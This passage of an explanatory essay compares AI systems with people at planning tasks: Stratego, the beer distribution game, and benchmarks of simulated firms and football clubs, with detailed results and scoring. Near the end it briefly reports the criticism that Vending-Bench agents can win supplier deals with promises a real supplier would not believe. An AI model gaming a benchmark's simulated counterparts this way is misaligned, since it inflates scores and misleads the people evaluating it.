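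Ataraxos faced a much better human baseline. Twenty games against one person, Niemeijer, would be thin evidence by themselves, but Ataraxos also won all four of its 50-game series in Barrage, a version with eight pieces a side, against three of the four top-ranked players. The games against Niemeijer used the normal online clock of 15 minutes plus three seconds a move. A slower clock might have helped him, but it is very unlikely to have reversed the result.

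So an AI system can plan better than the best human player when an opponent is reacting to it and hiding the information it needs most. This is closer to strategy than anything in the programming contests. It is narrower evidence for the claim that AI systems optimise dozens of variables at once, because Ataraxos makes only one decision each turn, which piece to move and where. The dozens of variables are facts about the opponent's pieces, which Ataraxos has to guess.

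### One objective and an exact copy of the task

Ataraxos had only one objective, to win, with a draw counting as half a win. But Stratego is full of trade-offs. A player may have to reveal a strong piece to capture a weaker one, or give up a Scout, a fast but low-value piece, to find out what stands on a square. Every practice game ended in a result, so over millions of games Ataraxos could learn which exchanges were worth making, including how much information justified losing a Scout.

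The bus town cannot learn its weighting through self-play, because self-play can only learn how to reach a goal it has been given. A simulator could run a timetable any number of times and calculate the cost and coverage each time, but the town would still have to choose w.

Ataraxos also needed 163 million games of practice, which would take someone playing ten games of Stratego a day about 45,000 years. It could play them in a week because Sokota and colleagues wrote a simulator that makes millions of moves a second and follows every rule exactly, including the limits on chasing an opponent's piece around the board. Each game needs its own simulator and training. The researchers used the same techniques for Barrage and for the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu, but trained a new system for each.

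Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only part of the map, also fits this pattern. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Their simulator can produce more than 40 million frames of the game per second.

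Most of what governments plan has no such simulator. The bus town could build a rough one from surveys and ticket sales, but it would contain mistakes, and a powerful planner tends to exploit mistakes in its model. Sokota and colleagues' tests of Ataraxos contain an example. The system has the exact rules of the game but no exact model of its opponent, so its search assumes that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would. The researchers therefore limit how far the search can move the final choice from what the system would have played without searching.

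| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search with the limit | 2,218 |
| Search without the limit | 1,733 |

On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Without the limit, Ataraxos played much worse with search than with no search, because the search chose moves that worked only against an opponent exactly like Ataraxos. A town that used an optimiser on a rough model of its residents would face the same risk, and would have no rating that could reveal the problem.

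Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, suggests that the system could help with military manoeuvres, business negotiations and cybersecurity. It might, but nobody has tried it in these areas yet. In a negotiation, the other side can propose terms that nobody had thought of, and its objectives may be hidden as well as its position. Sokota and colleagues make a more limited claim, about problems for which "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

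### Four firms and a lot of beer

The beer distribution game is easy to simulate, yet people are remarkably bad at it. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain or, at the factory, how many to brew. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to one another. Their shared goal is to minimise the chain's total cost. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a firm owes its customer costs $1.00.

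Avoiding excess stock conflicts with avoiding shortages, but the rules combine the two objectives into one by counting a missing case exactly twice as much as a spare one. The players therefore receive the equivalent of w in the bus plans with their instructions.

The classic study is Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), published as a journal article in 1989. Sterman collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records. The 44 players in those games were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and business executives. The only change during the game was that customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on.

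| | Average cost of the human teams | Cost with a good ordering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | $380 | $54 |
| Whole chain | $2,028 | $204 |

The teams' costs were ten times the rule's. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because Sterman searched for its best settings on the same pattern of demand that the players faced without warning. But the most extreme games tended to have the worst-kept records, so the 11 games he used probably make the players look slightly better than they were.

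### How eight cases become thirty-one

Suppose every firm starts with 12 cases in stock and four arriving each week. Each player orders as many cases as the firm's customer just ordered, plus half the number needed to bring the stock back to 12, rounded up. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer arrives two weeks after the supplier ships it.

In week 5 the customers take eight cases. The retailer receives four, so its stock falls to eight and it orders 8 + 2 = 10. In week 6 the retailer's stock falls to four and its order rises to 8 + 4 = 12. Meanwhile, the retailer's earlier order for 10 leaves the wholesaler with six cases in stock, so the wholesaler orders 10 + 3 = 13.

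| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 13 | 26 | 31 | 25 |

By week 8 the wholesaler has ordered 58 cases in three weeks, and none of them has arrived. Each week the player sees the same empty shelves and orders again to fill them. When the beer arrives, there is far too much of it, so everyone stops ordering and the firms at the top of the chain have nobody to sell to. The swings in orders grow from the customer to the factory, which is called the bullwhip effect. In Sterman's games the retailers' orders peaked at 15 cases a week on average, the wholesalers' at 19, the distributors' at 27 and the factories' at 32.

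Sterman compares the mistake to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not come yet. He described the players' behaviour with a formula, in which any backlog counts as negative stock:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × cases on order).

Here a is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and b is the share of the cases on order that the player takes into account. The best values Sterman found were 1 for both. The players averaged 0.26 for a and 0.34 for b, and only five of the 44 took account of more than two-thirds of what they had already ordered. Replacing each player with the formula fitted to that player's own decisions would have cut costs by about 5%, only because a formula is consistent. Dawes found the same effect with clinical judgements.

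Most of the players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them afterwards to draw what the customers had bought, they typically drew a steep rise to a peak of 12 to 40 cases a week, then a collapse. Some refused to believe the real figures.

A player needs only four or five numbers to use the formula, and can add them up one at a time on paper. So the beer game is only weak evidence that people plan badly because they cannot hold enough variables in mind. The players had the numbers they needed on a record sheet or could work them out, but gave too little attention to one of them.

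### Language models against students

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four jobs to language models. They ran each set-up 30 times and compared it with 12 groups totalling more than 100 Georgia Tech students. They report that the best set-up's costs were 80% lower than the student teams' costs.

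In that set-up, a central program told all four agents what the customers had bought that week, and a budget cap stopped them from overspending. Long and colleagues also mention improved prompts, but the 80% in their results comes from the shared data and the cap alone. The table gives the average cost of a 20-week game.

| Player | No aids | Shared customer demand and a budget cap |
|---|---|---|
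| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,063 |
| A small Qwen model | $728 | $652 |
| Student teams | $3,207 | not tested |

(Long and colleagues call the small model Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B in their results, so it is unclear which one they used.)

The student teams' costs varied widely, and their average leaves out one team whose costs reached $208,920. Of the other 11, four did very badly, with costs between $4,700 and $8,800, while the middle team spent $1,735 and the best spent $695.50. GPT-5 mini without aids therefore had costs a third below the students' average but did worse than seven of the 11 teams. With both aids, the small Qwen model did much better, and its average cost over 30 games was slightly lower than the best student team's single result.

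The human teams and the agents with these aids played under different conditions, although *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues on the same experiment, says the agents beat human teams "operating under identical conditions". Under the rules of the game, only the retailer among the students could see customer demand, and neither article mentions a budget cap for the students.

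It is less clear how much the aids matter. Without any aids, the small Qwen model's costs were still 77% lower than the students', so the aids explain very little of its lead. They explain about half of Llama 4 Maverick's. Telling the students about demand might not have helped them much. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the swings in orders persist even when all the players know the range of demand and how likely each level is, although this is not quite the same as seeing each week's sales. A budget cap would probably have helped more, because it prevents enormous orders, and it is difficult to spend $208,920 on a chain that sells eight cases a week without placing some.

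The students were undergraduates, who are among the weakest human baselines. Long and colleagues reply that students and experienced managers did about equally well at the beer game in earlier research. Their reply is fair, and Sterman's executives also played badly. But a real supply-chain manager would have software and could phone the supplier.

### The same game, thirty times

The AI agents were also unreliable. Long and colleagues ran the same 25-week game 30 times with the same customers and instructions, and costs varied widely. In the table, variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

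| Model, no aids | Average cost | Variation between runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| The small Qwen model | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |

The retailer's orders varied little between runs, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The variation also grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this agent bullwhip. It happened even when customers bought four cases every week, so the agents themselves were causing the variation.

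A simplified model shows why. Each firm forecasts demand by giving a weight of λ to the latest order and 1 − λ to its previous forecast, and it aims to have θ weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order. Suppose that each firm's target also wobbles at random, with variance σ². Even if demand never changes, the variance of the orders from the k-th firm up the chain is at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(k−1)), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

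With θ = 4 and λ = 0.1, Γ is 1.97, so each firm roughly doubles the noise it receives and adds some of its own. The variance is 2σ² for the retailer and at least 29σ² for the factory, more than 14 times as much. The calculation doesn't assume that the noise comes from a language model. The student teams' costs varied by about 90% of their average, but that figure compares different people rather than repeated games by the same people.

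Asking a model for the same decision 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy and were not just occasionally unlucky. The models often overreacted to backlogs or failed to account for beer already on its way, as Sterman's players had.

Two other fixes did work, at least on the small Qwen model. The first capped each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand. The second was further training, in which the model played batches of practice games with invented patterns of demand. The training software reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than the same firm's decisions in the same week of the other games in the batch.

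| The small Qwen model, 25 weeks | Average cost | Variation between runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Further training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The cap needs no training, but it needs a good estimate of total demand, which a real firm would not have in advance. The training depends on a simulator, as Ataraxos's did, and on sharing what each firm learns. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. The successful version also scored each decision by the costs of the firm that made it, so the main difference seems to be that it pooled the experience of all four firms in one model. Long and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that agents must learn from the costs of the whole system.

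### What a simple rule would have scored

Long and colleagues do not report how an ordering rule would have done in their version of the game, but simple arithmetic gives a rough answer. Suppose the game starts as Sterman's did, with 12 cases in each firm's stock and four arriving each week, and that beer takes three weeks to arrive, as Long and colleagues told the agents. Suppose also that each firm follows a very simple rule and orders exactly what its customer has just ordered.

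When demand rises to eight, the retailer's stock falls from 12 to eight, then to four, then to zero. From then on eight cases arrive and eight leave every week. The same thing happens to the wholesaler a week later, and so on up the chain. Each firm pays $6 a week until the change reaches it, then $4, then $2, then nothing. That comes to $30 for the retailer, $36 for the wholesaler, $42 for the distributor and $48 for the factory. The total is $156, less than a quarter of what the best AI set-up spent.

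This is partly luck, because losing four cases a week for three weeks uses up exactly the starting stock of 12. If beer took a fourth week to arrive, the firms would run out, the shortages would spread down the chain, and the same rule would cost roughly $400 to $500 over 20 weeks. That still beats every AI set-up and every student team, but the rule also benefits from demand changing only once. A fairer comparison would use the order-up-to rule from inventory textbooks, in games where demand keeps changing. Under that rule, a firm adds its stock to what it has on order, subtracts what it owes, and orders enough to bring the total up to a target, which should be fixed before anyone sees the demand. Sterman's $204 came from a rule of this kind, in games of about 36 weeks.

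The better language models seem to have tried the same thing. Long and colleagues note in their earlier article that newer models often used an order-up-to policy, while older ones could not give a coherent reason for their orders. The models that beat the students may have done so by following a standard formula more faithfully than the students did. A spreadsheet would follow it perfectly and would place the same orders in all 30 runs if demand were the same.

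## Read the results from simulated companies and clubs

Someone who runs a company has to set prices, borrow, hire and invest at once, while each player in the beer game makes only one decision a week. Each of the company's choices also affects what the others can achieve years later. Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of simulated car makers, lenders, start-ups and football clubs. These simulations are closer to strategy than board games or programming contests, because they combine many linked decisions with hidden information and slow consequences. Their results conflict. Language models did much worse than two finance professionals in one simulation, and better than most first-time players in another. Claude Fable 5 was the best model in two of the simulations, but it lost to a simple script in one and easily beat a simple script in the other.

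### When profit is not the only goal

In a 2024 experiment at the University of Cambridge, 344 participants each ran a simulated car company. TechSpot reports that they included students and senior executives at a South Asian bank, and that GPT-4o played the same game. Players had to raise the company's stock-market value and avoid being dismissed by a virtual board for as long as possible.

According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), AI did better than the human players on profitability and market share. TechSpot adds that the AI also designed better cars because it worked from parts, prices and customers' preferences, while people followed their own taste in features such as the car's shape. But the board fired GPT-4o first, then the executives, and the students last. Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, blamed shocks such as the collapse in demand during the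 pandemic. Entrepreneur quotes him as saying the AI was "not very good at handling abrupt changes".

Who won therefore depends on how much weight survival gets relative to profit. The business school's account of the results does not mention the dismissals, and Mudassir founded the company that designed the game. GPT-4o is far behind today's models, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

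Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, ran a larger comparison with Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player manages a battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue and a new one brings in the rest. Each year the player enters 14 numbers: a sales forecast and a price for each technology, and research budgets for five aspects of each. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established technology. Sales of the new one can grow very quickly, but only after several years of steady research spending, which reduces profit in the meantime.

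Allen and McDonald compared 34 language models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. They changed the names of the company, its products and its markets so that the models would not recognise the exercise from their training data. The score is the average of three measures: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology in the final year. Each measure is scaled from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best.

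Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the students' average, but the later GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell below it. These newer models made good profits but neglected the new technology. GPT-5, for example, paused research on it because of "long lead times". The newer models were also dismissed earlier, often for missing their sales forecasts or making losses, but the same pattern appeared in an easier version of the game without dismissals.

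Some of this is probably a lack of foresight, but a model could also do badly just by guessing the wrong weighting. The standard instructions did not tell the models which of the three measures mattered, and the game does not tell the students either. A run with the highest profit and the lowest figures on the other two measures would score 0.33, while a run halfway between worst and best on all three would score 0.5. If profit counted for more than half of the score, the first run would win.

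Allen and McDonald tested this by telling the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 improved slightly but still did worse than the best older models had done without the hint, so a wrong guess cannot fully explain its weaker performance. The same hint made o3-mini do much worse, because it neglected the established business and the company ran out of profits. The students also had a hint, since they were taking a course on how firms balance old and new technologies.

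### One action a month

Running out of money was the main danger in EnterpriseArena, which Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, built to test language models as finance chiefs. The company lends to consumers and starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. The game lasts 132 months. Each month the player can do one of three things:

- close the books, which produces accurate accounts
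- ask for money from investors or lenders
- do nothing.

Four reporting tools give partial information, such as the cash balance or the state of the market, and the player can use them up to 20 times a month. A request for money may fail. If it succeeds, it brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later. Debt is easier to get than investment but adds interest payments. If the company's cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise

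score = 5 × revenue in the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool uses.

Two finance professionals, one with more than eight years of experience and the other with more than 14, played the same game. The table compares them with six of the 11 models.

| Player | Runs survived | Average score ($ million) | Share of actions spent closing the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | 152.2 | 94.3% |
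| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 78.8 | 28.1% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 29.2 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 26.1 | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 20.0 | 26.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 16.0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0 | 0.6% |

The 11 models' scores average about $17 million. Han and colleagues report that 16% of the models' runs survived, although that figure seems to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Most of the failed runs ended between months 40 and 60, during a downturn in the simulated economy. The professionals had raised a lot of money in the first 20 months and could use it to keep operating. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did something similar. GPT-5.4 looked into the company's position in the first month and then did almost nothing until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B made one forecast after another but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until it was nearly too late.

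This is the clearest human win in any of these simulations, and the professionals are a much stronger baseline than students, but there were only two. If each played once, the reported spread implies that one scored about $131 million and the other about $173 million. GLM-5's average comes from five runs, four of which scored zero, so the other run must have scored about $146 million, between those two figures. The model could apparently run the company about as well as the professionals did, but it usually went bankrupt.

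The professionals may also have had an advantage. Han and colleagues had asked two experts, with the same lengths of experience as the professionals, to check the simulator's finances, including complete runs. If these were the same two people, they may have known that a downturn was coming, because the economy follows the same path in every run. A script that closed the books most months and raised money early might also have done well, but the main results include no scripted baseline.

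The number of variables can hardly explain why the models failed, because a player makes only one choice out of three each month and, if the choice is to raise money, sets the amount and type of funding. Most of the models should have checked the accounts more often and raised money before they needed it.

### A script that kept to a few choices

The CEO-Bench simulation involves far more decisions (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026, *CEO-BENCH*). An agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Its 34 tools cover prices, advertising, research, computing capacity, customer support and negotiations with business customers. It also has a database of 19 tables and can write programs to analyse the data or carry out its decisions.

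The simulated market has 26 customer groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Customers subscribe if the product seems good enough for its price, but the agent has to work out what each group considers good enough from sales, cancellations, complaints and social media posts. The agent can also set a separate advertising budget for each customer group on each channel. With five channels, that could mean up to 130 decision variables for advertising alone.

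A rival company makes the task harder by reacting to the agent. When the agent improves its product, the rival raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement. Chen and colleagues found that the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they removed the rival.

The only objective is cash at the end, and bankruptcy ends the run. Each of the 16 models had three runs, and the main comparison uses each model's best run.

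| Player | Final cash, best run ($ million) | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based script | 15.8 | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.6 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.4 | 0 of 3 |

The other 12 models all finished with less than $0.1 million, and four of them went bankrupt in every run.

The stronger agents handled the detail by writing code. On day 231, Claude Opus 4.8 grouped customers by plan and length of subscription. It found that 71% of the longest-standing customers on one plan had cancelled when their renewals came up, compared with 3% on another. It used these rates to forecast the next week's income. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to project its cash through the final weeks under several assumptions about how many customers would leave.

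The script that beat them all makes very few decisions. It keeps prices, usage limits and product tiers fixed, concentrates its advertising and development on a small set of customer groups, and adjusts computing capacity to recent demand. This fits Van den Steen's view of strategy as the smallest set of choices that guides the other choices.

However, Chen and colleagues found the script's settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and keeping the best, while the models had no practice runs. Sterman's ordering rule for the beer game had the same advantage over its human players. So a few well-chosen settings can beat the best agents, but someone who had to choose them without testing them first might have chosen badly. The script was probably also far from optimal, since Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a company could finish with up to $2.2 billion.

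Counting only cash also rewards behaviour that a real board would not accept. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers by day 420 of its best run, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers around the middle of the simulation. Both still count among the three successes because they finished with more than $1 million in cash. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers until the final week. An investor choosing a company to own on day 501 would surely prefer Fable's, by more than the difference in cash suggests.

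### What a league title is worth

Football club owners usually want both trophies and money, and *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines these objectives into a single score. It gives a language model a simulated club to manage for 20 seasons, with 26 tools and between 340 and 400 decision points. All 16 clubs in the league begin with the same budget. The model buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, picks teams, and invests in facilities and young players. A board can dismiss it for poor results or poor finances.

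Nobody can see a player's true ability. Scouts give only a range, and each scout has a permanent bias. Clubs set a hidden minimum price for each player and raise it after a low bid. Each decision point starts a new conversation, so the model has access to its earlier plans only if it wrote them in a notebook.

For a club that completes all 20 seasons and gains value, the score is

score = 18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80).

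H is the club's honours points, with 100 for winning the league and 20 for finishing in the top four. V is the growth in the club's net worth and M is the value of its players, both in millions of the game's credits, adjusted for inflation and averaged over the last three seasons. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each further gain count for less. A first title raises the first term from 0 to 18 ln(160/60), or about 17.7 points. A second raises it to 18 ln(260/60), which adds about 8.7.

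This determines how much money a manager should give up for a title. For a club whose net worth has already grown by 100 million credits, the last column of the table shows how much more growth would earn as many points as the title.

| Title | Points added | Growth worth the same (million credits) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17.7 | 680 |
| Second | 8.7 | 195 |
| Third | 5.9 | 110 |
| Eleventh | 1.6 | 25 |

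Like w in the bus plans, the formula sets an exchange rate, but here the rate changes as the club succeeds. Wang and colleagues chose its numbers before the scored runs, partly to make sure that better scripts scored higher than worse ones. They did not ask owners or supporters what a title was worth to them. Supporters who care as much about the eleventh title as the first might rank the managers differently.

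In the main version of the test, each model played three times against 15 scripted clubs. Six people who had never played the game also managed a club once each.

| Manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Script that can see hidden information | 95.54 |
| Claude Fable 5, best model | 90.94 |
| Kimi K2.6, second-best model | 88.49 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, middle of the 15 models | 80.66 |
| Best human player | 74.64 |
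| Second-best human player | 59.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, weakest model | 36.90 |
| Ordinary hand-written script | 17.05 |
| Other four human players | 5.39, 2.47, 0.41 and −3.78 |
| No action at all | −0.90 |
| Random actions | −17.21 |

Twelve of the 15 models had a higher average than the best human player. The board dismissed four of the six people for good between the eighth and thirteenth seasons. These people are a weak baseline, because they were learning the rules as they played, and most of them spent five hours or less in total, though the best player spent ten. One of the six used a language model to write a program that displayed information the game leaves out, so the human results were not entirely unaided.

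Claude Fable 5 scored 95% as high as the script with full information, but the scale is logarithmic, so the gap may be larger than it sounds. If the whole 4.6-point gap came from growth in net worth, the script's club would have grown nearly 60% more.

Wang and colleagues also put all 15 models and the ordinary script in one league, where they competed for the same players. Claude Fable 5 again had the highest score, 76.26, but Kimi K2.6 fell from second place to ninth and GPT-5.6 Terra from third to tenth. The board permanently dismissed two models. Ten different models won the shared league at least once, whereas the best managers had won year after year against scripted clubs. Claude Fable 5 adapted by making 4.6 offers for players a season, compared with one every two seasons against the scripts. There was only one shared league, so small differences in its final scores mean little, but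 the large changes in rank suggest that success against predictable opponents is a poor guide to success against opponents who react.

### Sound plans that went nowhere

The records of these runs show mistakes that the final score doesn't. In FM-Bench, the models never worked out what other clubs would accept for their players. The script that can see the hidden minimum prices needs one offer per signing, while Claude Fable 5 needed nine, the median model 30 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 73. Nobody could manage with one offer without seeing those prices, but a manager who still needs dozens after 20 seasons has learned little from the rejections. At least one human player had the same trouble and paid more after annoying sellers with low bids.

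Other mistakes involved timing. Gemini 3.5 Flash was still building facilities in the nineteenth season, too late for them to pay off. Models tended to score higher if they cut such spending towards the end, renewed contracts early or kept little cash idle. With only 15 models, these correlations are suggestive at best. The amount of text a model processed did not predict its score.

Claude Opus 4.8 did recognise one of its mistakes. In the tenth year of the shared league, it wrote in its notebook that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In the nineteenth year, it noted that the score discounted its reserves and that it should spend them on young players. It still finished with about 2,100 million credits unspent.

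In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had agents play Civilization VI, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations over 300 turns or more. The agents had 76 tools and played against the game's built-in computer opponents. A player can win in six ways, including conquest, scientific progress and diplomacy, and so has to watch which of these each rival is close to achieving. The agents won only three of 23 games, all through science in the easier of two scenarios.

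A person playing Civilization sees a lot of information on the screen without asking for it, whereas the agents saw only what they requested. Under their written guide, they were supposed to check every 20 turns how close each civilisation was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In eight of their 20 defeats, they did not check during the last 20 turns, although a check would have revealed the threat. Andrews and colleagues do not know whether the agents could have saved those games. A program that delivered the information automatically would at least prevent these missed checks.

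The agents also kept a diary of what they intended to do over the next five to ten turns. Andrews and colleagues took 142 of these commitments from 13 games and calculated

follow-through = (commitments kept + ½ × commitments partly kept) ÷ all commitments.

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 followed through on between 48.2% and 65.8% of their plans within ten turns. Allowing 20 turns raised the overall figure only from 57.7% to 63.4%. The models may have had good reason to abandon some plans, but this measure cannot distinguish those cases from neglect.

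These figures are hard to judge without results from human players or a script using the same tools. Dörner's less successful mayors also jumped from one problem to another. Even so, an agent that keeps only about half of its commitments needs a person or program to follow up on the rest.

### Why the results disagree

| Simulation | Decisions | What counted | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
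| Cambridge car company | Prices, products and stock | Company value and survival | Students and bank executives | AI ahead on profit and market share, people on survival |
| Back Bay Battery | 14 numbers a year for 8 years | Profit, revenue and new technology, equally weighted | 249 MBA students | Some early-2025 models above the student average, later ones below |
| EnterpriseArena | One action a month for 132 months | Company value, or zero if bankrupt | Two finance professionals | Professionals far ahead |
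| CEO-Bench | 34 tools for 500 days | Final cash in the best of three runs | A script tuned in the simulator | Script ahead of all 16 models |
| FM-Bench | 26 tools for 20 seasons | Titles, net worth and squad value | Six beginners and an ordinary script | 12 of 15 models ahead of the best beginner, all ahead of the script |
| CivBench | 76 tools for 300 turns or more | Winning | The game's computer opponents | 3 wins for the agents in 23 games |

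Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of opponent. Claude Fable 5 finished $3 million behind the script in CEO-Bench and 74 points ahead of the ordinary script in FM-Bench. Chen and colleagues searched for the best version of the CEO-Bench script. Wang and colleagues wrote the FM-Bench script by hand, using sensible rules such as keeping wages below 60% of revenue, and the club's board usually dismissed it before the end. A similar search in FM-Bench might have produced a much stronger script. The human baselines differ just as much, from first-time players to professionals with years of experience in the job.

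The professionals also faced weaker models. EnterpriseArena's results include GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Haiku 4.5 went bankrupt in two of its three CEO-Bench runs and came last among the models playing alone in FM-Bench, so its poor result as a finance chief is unsurprising. EnterpriseArena therefore doesn't show that today's best models would lose to the same two people. None of the results here covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

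Newer or larger models do not always do better, though. GPT-5 did worse than o3-mini at running the battery company, and Qwen3.5-9B scored almost five times as much as Qwen3.5-397B in EnterpriseArena. A model that manages one simulated organisation well also may not manage another well. Kimi K2.6 came second among the models playing alone in FM-Bench but tenth in CEO-Bench, where its best run ended with $43,598.

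The software around a model also affects its results. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their own simple set-up, then in Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The models took far fewer steps per simulated day in those tools and did worse.

Some of the difference comes from how researchers combine several runs. CEO-Bench's main table ranks models by their best run. If it averaged all three and counted bankruptcy as zero, as EnterpriseArena does, GPT-5.6 Sol's $11.3 million would fall to about $3.8 million. If EnterpriseArena counted only the best run, GLM-5 would look roughly as good as the professionals. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and the main score is the average of five runs. Averages are more useful to a town, which cannot run its only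 bus network three times and keep the best result.

The rules of the simulated world can distort a result too. Chen and colleagues criticise the Vending-Bench tests because a language model plays the suppliers, and an agent may win better terms with promises that a real supplier would not believe. In CEO-Bench, fixed rules determine almost everything customers do, which prevents this kind of cheating but also favours a script tuned to those rules.

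The number of decision variables does not explain the pattern. The models did worst against people in EnterpriseArena, where they had the fewest choices, and did well against people in FM-Bench, where they had to manage a whole squad. The two simulations differ in too many other ways for this to prove that models cope better with more variables.

The simulations also had very few objectives. CEO-Bench has one, and Back Bay Battery and FM-Bench each combine three using weights the researchers chose. Civilization VI has six ways to win, but a player needs only one and can neglect the other five, apart from stopping rivals who pursue them. A government that runs schools, hospitals and an army cannot neglect all but one of them.

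## Check strategic judgements against real outcomes

In a simulated company, the researchers who write the rules also decide which strategies succeed. They don't control the outcomes of real crowdfunding campaigns, elections or companies, and in two kinds of contest, AI systems and people have tried to predict such outcomes before they were known. The US Air Force has also compared AI tools with officers at military planning, which is closer to strategy than prediction is, but evaluators scored the plans without testing them against a real enemy.

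### Thirty products in search of money

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran their contest on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to products still in development. Csaszar also argues in the printed debate that AI can take strategy beyond human cognition. The team picked 30 American technology projects that were still collecting pledges and had launched after every model's training data ended, so the outcomes could not have been in that data. Nineteen language models and two groups of people predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers publicly archived all the predictions before the outcomes were known.

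Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words that GPT-5 wrote from the campaign pages. The summaries covered the product, the team and the risks, but left out names, comments and the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. A project's rank depended on how many comparisons it won.

The first human group was 346 employed managers, recruited online, with experience evaluating business alternatives. Each judged three pairs of projects, so no manager saw more than six of the 30, and the researchers pooled the votes into one ranking. The second group was three MBA-trained investors, who ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without the internet. Calling them investors is a slight overstatement, because they were students or recent graduates of a business school, though they had worked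 in fields such as venture capital and consulting.

### How to score a ranking

The main measure is rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a perfectly reversed one. Here are five of the real projects with an invented forecast.

| Project | Money raised | Actual rank | Forecast rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control ring for keyboard users | $481,926 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
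| Modular vacuum cleaner | $428,684 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot carpet cleaner | $74,373 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Basketball app | $15,600 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Travel app | $35 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 8. With n projects,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)),

which here is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The same forecast puts seven of the ten possible pairs in the right order. Rank correlation ignores the size of the sums, so confusing two apps that raised almost nothing costs as much as confusing the two most successful products. Csaszar and colleagues therefore also measured how much money a judge's top five projects raised, as a share of what the real top five raised.

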